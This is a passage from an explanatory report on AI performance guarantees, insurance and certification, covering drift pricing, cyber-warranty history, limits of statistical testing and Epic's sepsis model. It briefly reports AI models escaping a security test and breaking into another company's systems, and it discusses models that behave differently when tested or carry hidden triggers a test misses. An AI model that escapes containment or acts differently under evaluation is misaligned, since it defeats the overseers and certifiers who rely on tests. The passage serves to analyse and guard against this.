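The insurer can also limit its exposure by keeping contracts short. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki consider a contract that costs *C* to renew, including the cost of retraining the model. Between renewals the model deteriorates, and the cost of carrying the extra risk grows at a steady rate *s*. The cheapest interval between renewals is √(2*C*/*s*). If renewal costs $8,000 and the quarterly cost of the extra risk rises by $1,000 every quarter, the parties should renew once a year. If that cost rises four times as fast, they should renew every six months.

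### Fifty lenders with the same model

Insurers rely on their customers not all having bad luck at once. Suppose an insurer sells the loan guarantee to fifty lenders at $6,000 each and collects $300,000 a quarter. If drift affects each lender independently, about five have a bad quarter on average, and the insurer pays out about what it collects. In 99 quarters out of 100, no more than ten do, and payouts stay below roughly $600,000.

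Now suppose that all fifty lenders use the same model, and a recession changes who applies for loans at all of them. In nine quarters out of ten, the insurer pays nothing. In the other, it pays all fifty lenders a total of about $3 million. The average is still $300,000 a quarter, but the insurer needs ten quarters' premiums at once, and the bad quarter may be its first.

In Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki's model, the premium is the expected payout, with a markup, plus a charge for the capital the insurer holds to cover quarters with unusually large losses. Suppose the insurer holds enough capital, on top of its expected payouts, to cover the average payout in its worst 5% of quarters, and its investors want a 2% quarterly return. The capital charge is then about $110 per lender if the failures are independent, but about $1,080 if they coincide.

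Failures are more likely to coincide when AI makes lending decisions than when human loan officers do, because the officers have different blind spots. Munich Re's *aiSure* page describes AI errors as systematic, because a model keeps making the same mistake until somebody finds and corrects it. The research organisation RAND also lists dependence on common models among the ways AI losses can accumulate, according to Hinton (2026) in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. Lenders that buy from different developers may still depend on the same underlying model, so an insurer can't judge its exposure from a list of customers and would have to ask which model each product is built on.

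An insurer can also cap its total payout, but the developer or the lenders then bear any losses above the cap. If a developer served 250 lenders on the terms above, one bad quarter would cost $15 million.

### What the companies sell, and what they do not publish

That is the most that Mosaic offers. In February 2026 it launched a product with Munich Re that provides up to 15 million in euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars, according to Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*. Mosaic sells the policies and decides which risks to accept, and Munich Re contributes technical expertise. The policies cover inaccurate output. Outages, data breaches and negligent deployment are left to a company's existing cyber and errors-and-omissions policies.

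The customers Munich Re names mostly use AI for narrow tasks where the right answer eventually becomes known. Barker, for example, values luxury assets that borrowers offer as security for loans. It promises to pay the difference if a valuation is wrong, and Munich Re covers that promise. Other customers sell fraud detection and earthquake warnings.

Armilla, an AI insurance specialist that acts on behalf of insurers, tests models and issues warranties on them. In November 2025 it announced a warranty for a model that the software company MKIII supplies to credit unions, which are member-owned lenders (Armilla, 2025). The model uses more than 4,000 variables about each borrower to predict whether a loan will default. The warranty pays for verified losses if the model's accuracy falls below thresholds that Armilla has verified.

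This is close to the loan example, except that MKIII's model predicts defaults, so its mistakes can take years to show. A guarantee that pays promptly would need an earlier measure, such as missed payments in the first few months.

According to Munich Re's August 2025 *Case Study*, aiSure also backs the MKIII model and covers losses that MKIII incurs from inaccurate predictions. Neither Armilla nor Munich Re explains how the two arrangements fit together. Armilla also does not disclose the threshold, maximum payout or price.

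Some warranties also cover generative AI. Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* mentions both a contract-review tool that had to meet accuracy benchmarks and a chatbot for law firms and financial companies, but does not name the vendors.

None of the three companies publishes its premiums or, more importantly, the claims it has paid. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that this type of cover already had claims experience, but he gave no figures. Without claims figures, a buyer can't tell whether a guarantee has rarely paid because the models are good or because the thresholds are too loose. The figures would also show whether insurers have estimated drift correctly.

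Regulatory filings do not provide the missing information. Hinton reports that RAND's September 2026 study found no standalone AI policies in the admitted market, where state-licensed insurers file their policies with regulators.

### When a guarantee counts as insurance

Any company can promise that its product will work, but selling insurance in the United States requires a licence. The boundary between a guarantee and insurance varies by state, and Selarnick and Hoffnagle (2025), in *A Regulatory Assessment of AI Performance Guarantees*, note a lack of precedent on AI guarantees. In general, a guarantee may fall outside insurance law if it is incidental to another legitimate business, such as selling software. Courts in several states consider the contract's "principal object and purpose".

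Whether a promise counts as a warranty or as insurance may also depend on how much control the seller has over the risk. A promise to pay for errors caused by a programming fault looks like a warranty because the developer could have prevented the fault, while one to pay when a recession changes a bank's applicants looks more like insurance.

Selarnick and Hoffnagle advise sellers who want to stay outside insurance law to exclude chance events beyond their reasonable control. In the loan example, nearly all of the fair premium comes from drift, so a developer that followed this advice could exclude most of the bad quarters that the bank wanted protection against. The American Bar Association article, by contrast, treats the unpredictability of drift as one of the features that make underperformance insurable.

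Selarnick and Hoffnagle also recommend including the guarantee's cost in the product's price, keeping payouts in line with that price, and not marketing the guarantee as a major new offering. These steps would also keep the guarantee small. If the loan developer charged $3 per application, or $30,000 a quarter, a warranty capped at its quarterly fees would cover only half of a $60,000 payout.

The developer can solve part of the problem by making its promise in the sales contract and separately buying cover from a licensed insurer for what it may owe. Bertram says regulators are comfortable with this structure because insurers already cover contractual payment obligations. A regulator could still ask whether the developer's own promise to the bank amounts to unlicensed insurance, particularly if the developer charges extra for it.

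The classification also matters to the bank, because regulators require licensed insurers to hold capital against the claims they may face. A software company that offers a warranty does not have to, even if it could owe fifty lenders $3 million in the same quarter.

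## Whether warranties and insurance reveal or improve quality

A licensed insurer's capital makes the bank more likely to get its money after a bad quarter. Supporters of warranties and insurance also hope that buyers will be able to tell good systems from bad ones by what their sellers promise, and that insurers will push developers to make their systems safer.

### Warranties as signals

In the 1970s the economist Michael Spence showed that an action can reveal hidden quality if it is harder or more expensive for those who lack the quality. Sanford Grossman applied similar reasoning to warranties in 1981. The same warranty costs the seller of an unreliable product more than the seller of a reliable one, because the unreliable product leads to more claims. If the warranty is too expensive for sellers of bad products, buyers can infer quality from it, and can assume that any seller who refuses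 to offer it has a bad product.

Suppose two developers are deciding whether to offer the loan guarantee from the pricing example, which pays about $60,000 in a quarter when drift raises the error rate to 8%. The better developer's model has such a quarter one time in ten, and the worse developer's model one time in two. The guarantee would therefore cost the better developer an average of $6,000 a quarter and the worse one $30,000. If banks will pay $20,000 a quarter more for a guaranteed model, the better developer gains an average of $14,000 a quarter by offering the guarantee. The worse developer would lose an average of $10,000, so it doesn't offer one.

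This works only under certain conditions:

- **Sellers know how often their products fail.** A developer that has never measured drift may guarantee the worse model in good faith.
- **Failures lead to payments.** Suppose the contract excludes errors caused by a change in the mix of applicants, and this removes nine-tenths of the payouts. The guarantee now costs the two developers $600 and $3,000. Both will offer it, and the bank learns nothing from it.
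- **Sellers expect to be around to pay.** A start-up that may close within a year can promise almost anything.
- **Buyers can compare promises.** A bank that cannot tell a broad guarantee from a narrow one will not pay more for the broad one.

If an insurer covers the guarantee and charges both developers the same premium, the guarantee costs them the same amount and no longer signals quality. An insured guarantee can reveal quality only if the insurer can tell the two models apart.

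### Fifteen cyber warranties

Security software, like AI, is hard for buyers to judge until somebody attacks. In 2014 the security firm WhiteHat promised to refund its fees and pay the first $250,000 of a customer's costs if hackers broke into the customer's systems. Other vendors followed. Woods and Simpson's *Cyber-Warranties as a Quality Signal for Information Security Products* sets out the theory that such promises could help buyers pick out effective products.

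*Cyber warranties* (Woods and Moore, 2020) compared that theory with the terms of 15 warranties. Ten offered only to repair or replace a defective product. The other five covered some consequences of an attack, with limits between $10,000 and $5 million. Four of these paid for costs such as notifying customers and hiring investigators, and one paid only ransoms. None of the 15 covered regulatory fines or claims by third parties.

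The exclusions were often closely tied to what the product did. A company that reviewed source code did not cover attacks through previously unknown flaws, which is reasonable, since it could not have looked for them. A backup provider excluded breaches caused by weak or stolen passwords. One monitoring service covered only attacks by sophisticated, persistent hackers, although cruder attacks are presumably easier to detect.

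Most of the warranties also imposed duties on the buyer, usually vague ones such as "proper maintenance and operation". Woods and Moore concluded that the warranties transferred too little risk to fix the market, and that their terms varied too much for buyers to compare them.

The advertised amounts could also mislead. Woods and Wolff (2024), in *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer*, found that the backup company Rubrik offered its $5 million warranty only to customers who stored five petabytes of data with it. Customers who stored a tenth of that or less got a $250,000 warranty. Two other vendors capped payment at $1,000 per infected machine, so a customer would need 1,000 infected machines to collect the advertised $1 million.

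There is some evidence that better products carry warranties. Woods (2023), in *Lemons and Liability*, collected 13,600 customer ratings of 31 products that protect laptops and other devices. The five products with warranties averaged 4.81 stars out of five, compared with 4.46 for the rest. Ratings also reflect things like customer service, as Woods acknowledges, and buyers struggle to judge protection even after installing a product. The difference is statistically significant across the ratings, but only five products had warranties, and one or two popular ones could account for much of it.

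There is little evidence on payouts, and it mostly comes from people with a commercial interest. CrowdStrike's chief executive said in 2022 that the company's warranty had not paid a claim in four years, according to Coalition, a cyber insurer that competes with warranties and employed Woods when he wrote the 2023 paper. Woods and Wolff describe a salesperson at another vendor who boasted that the vendor had never paid a claim. They found it implausible that none of its customers had suffered an incident. As with AI guarantees, a lack of payouts could reflect either a good product or narrow cover. The signalling argument depends on bad vendors paying often, and nobody has published data showing that they do.

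Woods and Moore do find one benefit. A vendor that has to pay when its product fails has a reason to write down what the product cannot do, and a customer who reads the exclusions learns something the advertising leaves out. This would be useful for AI even if the payouts were small. If a developer refuses to guarantee its loan model for applicants with short credit histories, the bank knows to test the model on those applicants first.

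An AI performance guarantee also avoids the disputes over cause that weaken cyber warranties. After a break-in, investigators often cannot settle on a single cause, so the vendor can dispute whether its product was at fault. The loan guarantee pays when the measured error rate exceeds 5%, whatever the cause, unless the contract excludes some causes.

### Moral hazard on both sides

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. Suppose the loan developer can spend $4,000 a quarter on monitoring, which cuts the chance of a quarter with $60,000 in claims from 20% to 10%. If the developer pays its own claims, monitoring saves it $6,000 a quarter on average, which is more than monitoring costs. If an insurer pays every claim for a fixed premium, monitoring saves the developer nothing. The insurer could leave part of the $60,000 loss with the developer, but that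 part would have to exceed $40,000 before monitoring paid for itself, leaving less than $20,000 insured.

A guarantee can also change the bank's behaviour. The bank might stop checking large loans by hand, or use the model for small businesses that the developer never tested it on. Cyber warranties place duties on the buyer that are meant to prevent this. One vendor even required customers to give up the right to change the product's settings. But every duty is also a possible reason to refuse a claim, and a vague duty is worse for the buyer than a strict one it can follow.

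The developer and the bank both influence the error rate, and they cannot each bear the whole loss. Shifting more of the loss to one gives the other less reason to be careful. Economists call this double moral hazard. Monitoring helps, so it matters a lot whether insurers can see what their customers are doing.

### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer that pays for a system's failures has an interest in preventing them. It can charge more to insure a dangerous system, demand improvements first, or refuse cover. The argument is that developers and deployers who need insurance will make their systems safer to get it.

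For insurance to improve quality, someone must have a loss to insure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on a state policy report, argues that insurance probably will not make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause unless the law holds them liable. A developer that owes nothing to wrongly refused applicants has no reason to insure against their claims. The insurer must also be able to measure each customer's risk, and competition must allow it to act on what it finds. Finally, reducing harm must be a cheaper way to cut claims than hiring better lawyers.

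In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) gives examples where these conditions seem to have held. After American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machinery also improved in that period, so the insurers' work does not explain the whole decline. In nuclear power, insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. A government report had estimated one per 20,000. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though he did the research before joining.

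### What cyber insurers did about security

Cyber insurance is a more recent test, and many people in government and industry expected it to succeed. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand the market because it believed insurers would spread good security practices faster than regulators could.

Early cyber insurers tried to reduce their customers' risk. Around 2000, according to Woods and Wolff, AIG gave a 25% discount to customers who passed a security audit, and one insurer estimated that the best insurers spent up to 30 cents of every premium dollar on helping clients reduce their risk. Then more insurers entered the market and replaced audits with questionnaires, and customers chose the insurers with the shortest questionnaires and the fewest requirements.

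This was profitable until ransomware spread. Among the largest US cyber insurers, the median share of premiums paid out in claims rose from 23.4% in 2018 to 76.9% in 2021. Insurers raised prices sharply, and some began scanning customers' networks from the internet. One technology-focused insurer reported a 65% drop in ransomware claims over a few months in 2020 after it warned customers about weaknesses it had found. Claims across the market levelled off in 2022, but Woods and Wolff say it is too early to credit insurers, partly because the war in Ukraine disrupted ransomware gangs.

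In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that cyber insurance has done little to strengthen security. Most insurers still set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a customer that invests in security pays about the same as one that does not. They expect the same of AI insurance, because the technology changes quickly and few insurers have the expertise to assess it. They make a partial exception for performance guarantees on narrow, established uses of AI.

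That exception matters for the loan model because a bank that re-examines its files produces thousands of observations a quarter, whereas lawsuits are rare. Suppose 2% of companies that use AI face a claim each year, and a safety practice would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an insurer would need to observe about 2,300 customers with the practice and 2,300 without it for a year, by which time many of them would be using a different model.

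Trout replies that insurers can cheaply test a live AI system by trying to make it fail, so they do not have to wait for claims. He also argues that even crude pricing has some value, because premiums that rise with the scale of deployment will at least make companies hesitate before deploying more. That may reduce total harm, but it gives a developer no reason to prefer a safer model to a more dangerous one deployed at the same scale.

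Trout also accepts the sceptics' point that, after a breach, insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduces what the insurer pays but doesn't make the customer safer. He proposes that the law require disclosure and assign liability more clearly.

### AI exclusions and silent policies

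So far, most large insurers have tried to avoid covering AI risks. Allen (2026) describes this change in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026. More than 60 American insurers have filed to use AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of these requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, under which a business could lose its cover because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a complaint. Insurers do not always apply the exclusions they file, and AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own.

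This kind of exclusion applies to good and bad systems alike. A hospital that carefully tested its diagnostic model loses cover just like one that never tested its model, so the exclusion gives neither a new reason to test.

Many other policies are silent on AI, neither including nor excluding it. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that this could lead to disputes over several kinds of claim. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review of the incident advised security chiefs to check how their policies define a "user", because a policy that covers misuse by employees and contractors may not cover an AI agent. The regulatory argument for insurance also fails for silent policies, because an insurer cannot charge for a risk it has not noticed. AIUC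 estimated in July 2026 that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent policies, though it has an interest in selling the alternative.

Insurers have reason to be cautious because the cost of a single AI failure is hard to predict. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over false information from its chatbot, while Google has faced a $110 million defamation claim over its AI search summaries. Insurers also had little data on how customers used AI, because they collected little of it, so most answers in a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market were based on opinion.

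A smaller market works roughly as the theory predicts. AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover to companies whose AI agents pass an outside audit and quarterly tests, and Beazley, another insurer, asks customers how they govern AI before it will cover them. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will grow as it did for cyber risk. They may well be right about the growth, but the cyber market grew without improving security much.

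### Four proposals from CSIS

Allen thinks cyber insurers failed as regulators because they lacked data, common standards and a way to check what customers told them. He makes four proposals to give AI insurers a better start:

1. **An incident database.** Companies would report AI failures anonymously to a federal agency, as pilots report near misses, and severe incidents in areas such as healthcare would be subject to compulsory reporting.
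2. **A federal and state working group on exclusions.** It would recommend how broad exclusions should be, map the gaps in cover, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's imposed a similar rule for cyber risk from 2019.
3. **A federal backstop.** The government would help pay for catastrophic losses, but only after insurers and the AI industry had paid a large share.
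4. **Licensed verifiers.** Independent bodies would check AI systems against published standards, and a successful check would carry legal weight in court. The nonprofit Fathom, which devised this scheme, also funded the paper.

The database seems the easiest to justify. Even Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurance will make AI safer, want regulators to require incident reports. Verification would help insurers distinguish between customers, and with a deadline, businesses would at least learn what they had bought.

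But missing information only partly explains what went wrong with cyber insurance. Early insurers required audits, then dropped them when competitors stopped asking for them. Even with an excellent database, an AI insurer that requires expensive tests could lose customers to one that requires only a form. To prevent this, insurers would need a common minimum standard that customers cannot avoid by switching.

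### Compulsory cover and losses no insurer can pay

Governments can stop companies from going without insurance by requiring it, as Massachusetts did for drivers in 1927. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends compulsory cover for certain uses of AI and strict liability, which applies without proof of fault, for some harms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modelled on that for nuclear power.

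Compulsory insurance makes an insurer's refusal much more powerful, because a company that nobody will insure has to stop operating. But it doesn't oblige insurers to be strict, and companies would still look for the least demanding insurer. If insurers refused the whole industry, the requirement would amount to a ban. In a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld points out that many injured people already have health insurance, so under strict liability customers would pay higher prices for cover that partly duplicates it.

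Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. AI companies would insure one another, so each would have a financial reason to care about the others' safety. American nuclear plants rely on a mutual for some risks and a joint pool of insurers for others. This arrangement probably made it harder for plant owners to shop around for a lax insurer, a practice that was the main problem in cyber insurance.

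Each of these arrangements can cover losses only up to a limit. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in one copyright settlement. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* considers a disaster that would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, as in Shavell's formula, the company pays nothing more if the disaster is worse. The essay proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, so that companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens.

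Public reinsurance, in which the government insures the insurers, can ensure that disaster victims are compensated, but it can also weaken the incentive to prevent disasters. Allen cites a July 2026 report by AIUC and others, which warns that the US terrorism insurance programme is in practice a subsidy and points to evidence of moral hazard. Allen therefore favours the nuclear model, in which each plant's own insurance pays first, the whole industry contributes next, and the government acts as a backstop. The AIUC report outlines a version for AI with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

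The nuclear scheme covers roughly a hundred reactors at known sites, and an accident at one is easy to identify. A fault in a widely used AI model might instead cause thousands of modest losses at otherwise unconnected companies. The law would have to define in advance when those losses count as one catastrophe. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drugmaker Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion. They settled in January 2024, a day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

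## Performance certification: what testing can and cannot establish

An insurer needs to know which models are worse before it can charge more for them, and a bank needs to know before it buys one without a guarantee. Performance certification is meant to provide this information. How much a bank can conclude from a certificate depends on what the certifier measured, how many cases the test included and how closely the bank's own applicants resemble those in the test.

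### The parts of a certificate

A certificate for the loan model needs seven parts.

| Part | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Version 3.2 | An update can change the error rate |
| Task | Approve or refuse personal loans | A model that does this well may be bad at setting interest rates |
| Operating conditions | Loans under $20,000, salaried applicants in one region, complete credit files | The result reveals little about other borrowers |
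| Metric | Share of decisions that loan officers would reverse | Another measure could rank the same models differently |
| Threshold | Below 5% | Without one, nobody can fail |
| Confidence | 95% | A bad model can get lucky in a short test |
| Expiry | One year, or the next update | Applicants and software change |

The confidence level is easy to leave out, but *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the UK's national measurement institute, insists that a measurement is incomplete without a stated uncertainty.

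A certifier can also examine the developer instead of the model, and vouch that the developer documents its training data, reviews its code and investigates complaints. Such a certificate remains valid after an update, and an inspection may uncover problems that a test would miss. But it contains no error rate, and good procedures are weaker evidence of a good product than they seem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*. For an observer who began with no opinion of the method, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, there is a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short. Even this assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and software engineers at the time had no accepted way to measure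 similarity.

### How many cases a test needs

A model with failure rate *p* has probability (1 − *p*)^*n* of passing *n* independent trials without a failure. If no failures occur, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. So 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000. If one failure occurs, the second claim requires about 47,000 trials.

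The loan model will make some errors, so the certifier has to decide how many to allow. Suppose the certifier wants 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 5%, and tests the model on 1,000 randomly chosen applications. A model with a true error rate of exactly 5% would make 50 errors on average, but it would make 40 or fewer about 8% of the time. That is more than the 5% chance that 95% confidence allows, so a model with 40 errors narrowly fails, even though its measured error rate is only 4%. A model with 38 errors passes, because a 5% model would make 38 or fewer only about 4% of the time.

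This protects the bank but often denies good developers a certificate. A model with a true error rate of 4% meets the standard but has only about a 41% chance of passing. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends choosing a sample size that limits both the risk of certifying a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one. Its example is a system with a failure rate about half the permitted maximum. For the loan model, that would be 2.5%, and about 400 cases would give it an 80% chance of passing. A 4% model needs about 2,800 cases for the same chance, and a 4.5% model needs more than 11,000, which is more applications than the bank receives in a quarter.

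These figures also hold only if the certifier draws cases at random from the stated operating conditions. A thousand applications from one branch in one week may share a local employer and other quirks, so they provide less evidence than a thousand independent cases.

### Failures too rare to test for

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the formula for clean trials to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least that safe, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

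Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes longer. If they were 20% safer, a test with an 80% chance of detecting this would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. If they were 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles. Injuries are more common than deaths, so they are easier to test for. Demonstrating at the same confidence that the fleet matches the human rate of reported injuries would take 3.9 million injury-free miles, or two months of driving.

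Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo, had logged about 1.3 million autonomous miles by 2015. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. This is strong evidence, but Waymo could collect it only by putting the cars into service. The figures also combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not establish a fatality rate. The human comparison excludes freeways and cities with much snow.

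Littlewood and Strigini found an even more severe limit for software that controls aircraft or nuclear plants. If a system has run for *t* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is one half. Aviation has a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. An observer with no other evidence would need to have watched the system run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of a billion more.

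Evidence other than testing can help, but it has to supply most of the confidence in the system. For example, an observer who can test a system for only 1,000 hours can conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours only if they more or less believed this before the test began.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited this argument and thought it still held. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more hours of operation, but the results depend on whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the simulated system's outputs is correct. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove, since the limit varies with the system and the available evidence. When a requirement is beyond that limit, they would have society decide openly whether to accept the risk, instead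 of claiming more than the evidence supports.

### "Bounding the Black Box"

Levy and Perl (2026) point out in *Bounding the Black Box* that AI laws require proof of acceptable risk without specifying how much risk is acceptable. They propose certifying systems in two stages. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a range of disturbances, ε, that the system must withstand. The developer then runs a statistical test, which the system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than δ. The test does not require access to the model's internals.

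Their example is a vision system for emergency braking. The test has five steps:

1. Draw random images of pedestrians that the system classifies correctly.
2. Make many altered copies of each image, with glare, lens scratches or sensor noise that stay within ε.
3. Record how much confidence the system gives to its strongest wrong answer for each copy.
4. Check that these scores follow a bell curve, transforming them if necessary, and use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would win.
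5. Average the results over all the images and add a safety margin. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one.

The first step limits the test to images that the system already classifies correctly, so a system that misses one pedestrian in ten in perfect weather could still pass. The certificate covers only whether correct answers stay correct under small disturbances. For the loan model, a similar test would check whether changing an applicant's income from $41,000 to $41,200 reverses a correct decision, but it would not measure how many decisions were correct to begin with.

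The fourth step depends on the bell curve. With a few thousand altered images, a developer can check the middle of the curve but not its far tail, where a one-in-a-billion failure would be. Levy and Perl acknowledge that some data do not fit the curve even after transformation, and that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. When the data do not fit, they suggest narrowing ε until the data fit and stating which conditions the certificate leaves out. The alternative is an exhaustive check, which is impractical for large networks.

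The safety margin is a bigger obstacle. Levy and Perl adopt aviation's target of one failure in a billion and note that a developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they do not give the result. At 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires

*n* ≥ ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

images, even if the test finds no failures. At a million images a second, that would take about 73,000 years. The aviation target is also per hour of operation, while the test measures failures per altered image, so the certifier would have to convert one into the other.

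The method is more practical for modest targets, but it still uses more test cases than necessary. If the loan model had a measured error rate of 4%, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 15,000 cases to certify a rate below 5% at 95% confidence. The simple count of errors used earlier would require about 1,350.

The experimental support comes from earlier work on the method. On small collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, its estimates were within 1% of exact calculations and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculations took hours. In a test of how language models handle typing errors, the estimates were close even though the scores did not follow a bell curve (for example, 94.44% against a true 94.61%). This accuracy is good enough for a threshold of a few per cent, but not for one in a billion. Levy and Perl present the braking example as a proof of concept, without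 measured results, and leave a trial on a real system to future work.

In their comparison with aviation, they credit its software standard with a record of no commercial crashes caused by certified software. But Littlewood and Strigini note that the one-in-a-billion requirement excluded software faults. In their account, which some readers called a caricature, the standard required a very low failure probability, acknowledged that nobody could prove it, and allowed other evidence instead. Aviation's record is therefore better evidence for careful engineering than for certification by statistical testing.

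The first stage of the proposal is the more useful half. Somebody has to decide whether a 5% error rate is acceptable for loans, and a public authority can be held accountable for that decision in a way a developer's engineers cannot.

### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals have seen how poorly a performance figure can transfer from one place to another. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The usual measure for such a model is the AUC, the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5.

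Epic had reported AUC values from 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, where 0.5 is chance. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan measured 0.63 in their own hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from outside evaluations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so the lowest result was slightly worse than chance.

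*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons. The model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, although a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Epic had also checked the model against a definition of sepsis that was not based on clinical criteria. Finally, the model's coefficients were fixed, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes, so each input had the same weight wherever the model ran.

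Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues then tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, which this time supported the developer's claim. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits.

A hospital needs to know much more than the AUC. When Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system. That threshold was a risk score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many cases or get too many alerts. Sepsis followed within four hours of only 2% to 4% of high scores. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed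 sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases.

More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### From the test to the bank

Epic's first model failed to transfer between hospitals, but a certified model can also fail where the certifier tested it. Drift alone can make the certified results a poor predictor of later performance, as it would have when group B doubled its share of the bank's applicants.

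Updates cause a similar problem, even when they are repairs. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could be than the old one. They see no way to rule this out except to run the software for a long time afterwards. That is a heavy burden for a developer that releases weekly updates, so some regulators, including the US Food and Drug Administration, approve certain changes in advance.

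A developer can also keep submitting a model until it passes. A model with a true error rate of exactly 5% has about a 4% chance of passing the 1,000-case test, but about a 36% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests, each with new cases. If the certifier expects ten attempts, it can restore the original level of protection by allowing at most 32 errors in each test instead of 38. It must also know about every attempt, including any at other certifiers.

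If the test cases stay the same, the developer can adjust the model to fit them. Levy and Perl recommend that a developer whose system fails find the conditions that caused the failure, retrain the system on them and test again. This is sensible engineering, but the final test should use cases that played no part in the retraining.

Some systems behave differently during a test. Volkswagen was exposed in 2015 for fitting diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves that tests of a model's outputs cannot rule out such differences. The proof uses two models that are identical except that one also responds to an input that is always zero in the test. For the loan model, this could be a field on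 the application form that is blank in every test file. Both models give the same answers throughout the test, however long it is, but their decisions may differ once customers start filling in the field.

The proof shows that such pairs can exist, but not that they are common. A test can also miss a trigger that is merely rare. If a trigger appears in one application in 10,000, a test of 1,000 applications has about a 90% chance of not including it. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certifiers need access to a model's internal workings. Such access is most helpful for simple models, where an examiner can see how much weight each input carries. For larger models, a certifier can at least mix test cases into the bank's live applications, which leaves fewer signals the model could use to distinguish them.

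### Models with no fixed task

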